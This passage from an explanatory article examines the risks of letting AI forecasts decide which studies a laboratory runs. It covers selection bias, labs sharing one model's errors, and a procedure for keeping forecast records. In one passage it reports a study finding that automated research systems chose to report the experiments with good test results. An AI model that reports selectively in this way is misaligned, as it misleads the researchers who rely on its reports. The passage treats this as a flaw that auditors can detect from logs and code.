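Agents can also commit too early to unpromising approaches. They did so in two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), even though the researchers had set a 48-hour exploration period before the agents could start writing a paper. Kanke cites an early 2026 risk assessment of four leading AI companies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR saw no sign that agents were choosing research directions or controlling spending at any of them.

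### Studies that nobody runs

Wang and colleagues and Kanke had results for the experiments that the models rejected, so they could see which rejections were wrong. A laboratory that uses forecasts to save money will not have such results.

Suppose a laboratory has 200 ideas, and a model gives 100 of them a 60% chance of success and the other 100 a 10% chance. In fact, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would succeed. The laboratory tests only the first group and gets 60 successes. The model looks perfectly calibrated because nobody finds out that 40 of the untested ideas would have succeeded.

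Using forecasts to choose which studies to run could do more lasting damage than publication bias, because a study that nobody ran leaves no evidence to correct the forecast, while an unpublished null result still exists in someone's files. Later models trained on the studies chosen this way may have the same gaps. Unexpected discoveries are especially at risk, since a model trained on past papers will tend to give them low probabilities.

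Vivalt proposes directing research towards topics where AI forecasts are uncertain, particularly where an answer could change a policy. This is better than funding whatever the model expects to succeed. In the school district's calculation, too, the trial was worth running only when the probability was neither very high nor very low. The proposal also has some support in economics, where the models' errors tended to be larger when their forecast ranges were wider.

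But a rule that favours uncertainty does not solve the problem of confident mistakes. In the example with 200 ideas, 10% is a confident forecast, so the rule would also skip the second group. The rule is even riskier in fields where models judge their own accuracy badly, as they did on *SciPredict*'s questions about the natural sciences.

A forecast's range can also be wide because the planned study is noisy. Suppose a model's uncertainty about one treatment's true effect is 0.05 SD, and a small trial would add a standard error of 0.20 SD. The forecast of the trial's result will have a spread of about 0.21 SD. For another treatment, the model's uncertainty is 0.12 SD and a larger trial would add only 0.05 SD, for a spread of 0.13 SD. The first forecast looks more uncertain, but researchers would learn more from the second trial. They should therefore ask the model for a range for the true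 effect that excludes the noise in the planned study.

The laboratory can catch confident mistakes by running some of the rejected studies, chosen at random. If it tried ten ideas from the group with 10% forecasts, about four would succeed on average, compared with one if the forecasts were right. Accurate forecasts would produce four or more successes only about 1% of the time, so even a small check could expose an error this large.

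Where testing is cheap, researchers can start with a model's forecast and depart from it if incoming data contradict it. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) describes LOLA, a system for testing online content. It uses a model's predictions to start an experiment, then adjusts its decisions based on what real people click.

### When many laboratories ask similar models

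One laboratory's mistake matters less if others make different ones. Suppose each laboratory has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good idea. If ten laboratories judge it independently, the chance that all of them reject it is about six in a million. If all ten rely on one model with the same error rate, the chance is 30%. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

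Switching to another company's model may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about world events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation among people is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro concludes that the three models act almost like a single forecaster.

That conclusion is too strong, because all forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcomes. If two people each tossed a coin to decide whether to answer 40% or 60%, their answers would be unrelated, but their errors would have a correlation of 0.96 on events that happen half the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related point that models may agree more than expected because some questions are easy and others hard.

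Other evidence does suggest that models have similar blind spots. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, analysed 219,655 research ideas from five models and five agent designs. The ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same research areas. Even ideas from different models were closer together than the human papers. Most of the models were small, but Kanke found a similar pattern in newer ones. For one paper, the four larger models all proposed the same check first, whether they worked alone or as teams.

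It is unclear whether people are adopting these shared errors. Spiro looked for signs that human forecasts had moved towards the models' mistakes after ChatGPT's release and found no significant effect. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it covered skilled forecasters, who may be less likely than most people to copy a model.

### A procedure for a laboratory

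A laboratory can find out whether forecasts help in its own field by keeping a record of them. Before collecting data, it should save the forecast, its range, the model's version and the full prompt. It should also repeat the request a few times and average the answers. When Vivalt repeated identical requests, the two sets of forecasts correlated at 0.90 to 0.99, so averaging removes only a little noise, but it takes almost no extra effort.

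The forecast should give the expected size of the result as well as the chance of "success", because success depends on the threshold the researchers choose. In Kanke's study, four agent set-ups tested the same claim, and reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three set-ups required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed.

The record should cover every study the laboratory starts, including null results and unpublished work. Otherwise it will have the same selection bias that makes the literature misleading. Laboratories that use AI agents should also keep the agents' logs and code. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found that two automated research systems favoured experiments with good test results when choosing what to report. An AI auditor looking for this and other flaws was right 51%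 of the time when it had only the finished papers, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

The laboratory should then compare the forecasts with simple alternatives. For effect sizes, these include zero, the average of the laboratory's past results, and the prediction of a regression on its own records. For published claims, the *p*-value formula is a good comparison. If the model does no better, the laboratory should use the simpler method, which is easier to check.

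A laboratory should check calibration separately for each field and type of measurement, since the same models ranked battery liquids almost perfectly on one property and no better than chance on another. For effect sizes, plotting past results against forecasts shows how much to shrink the next forecast. Probabilities take longer to check. If the model gives 50 studies a 70% chance of success, the share that succeed has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is small enough to detect gross overconfidence but not a small bias. Laboratories in the same field could pool their records to get an answer sooner. Until then, they can use forecasts to decide which pilot to run first or to make estimates from human data more precise, but they should not cancel a study because of a low forecast alone.
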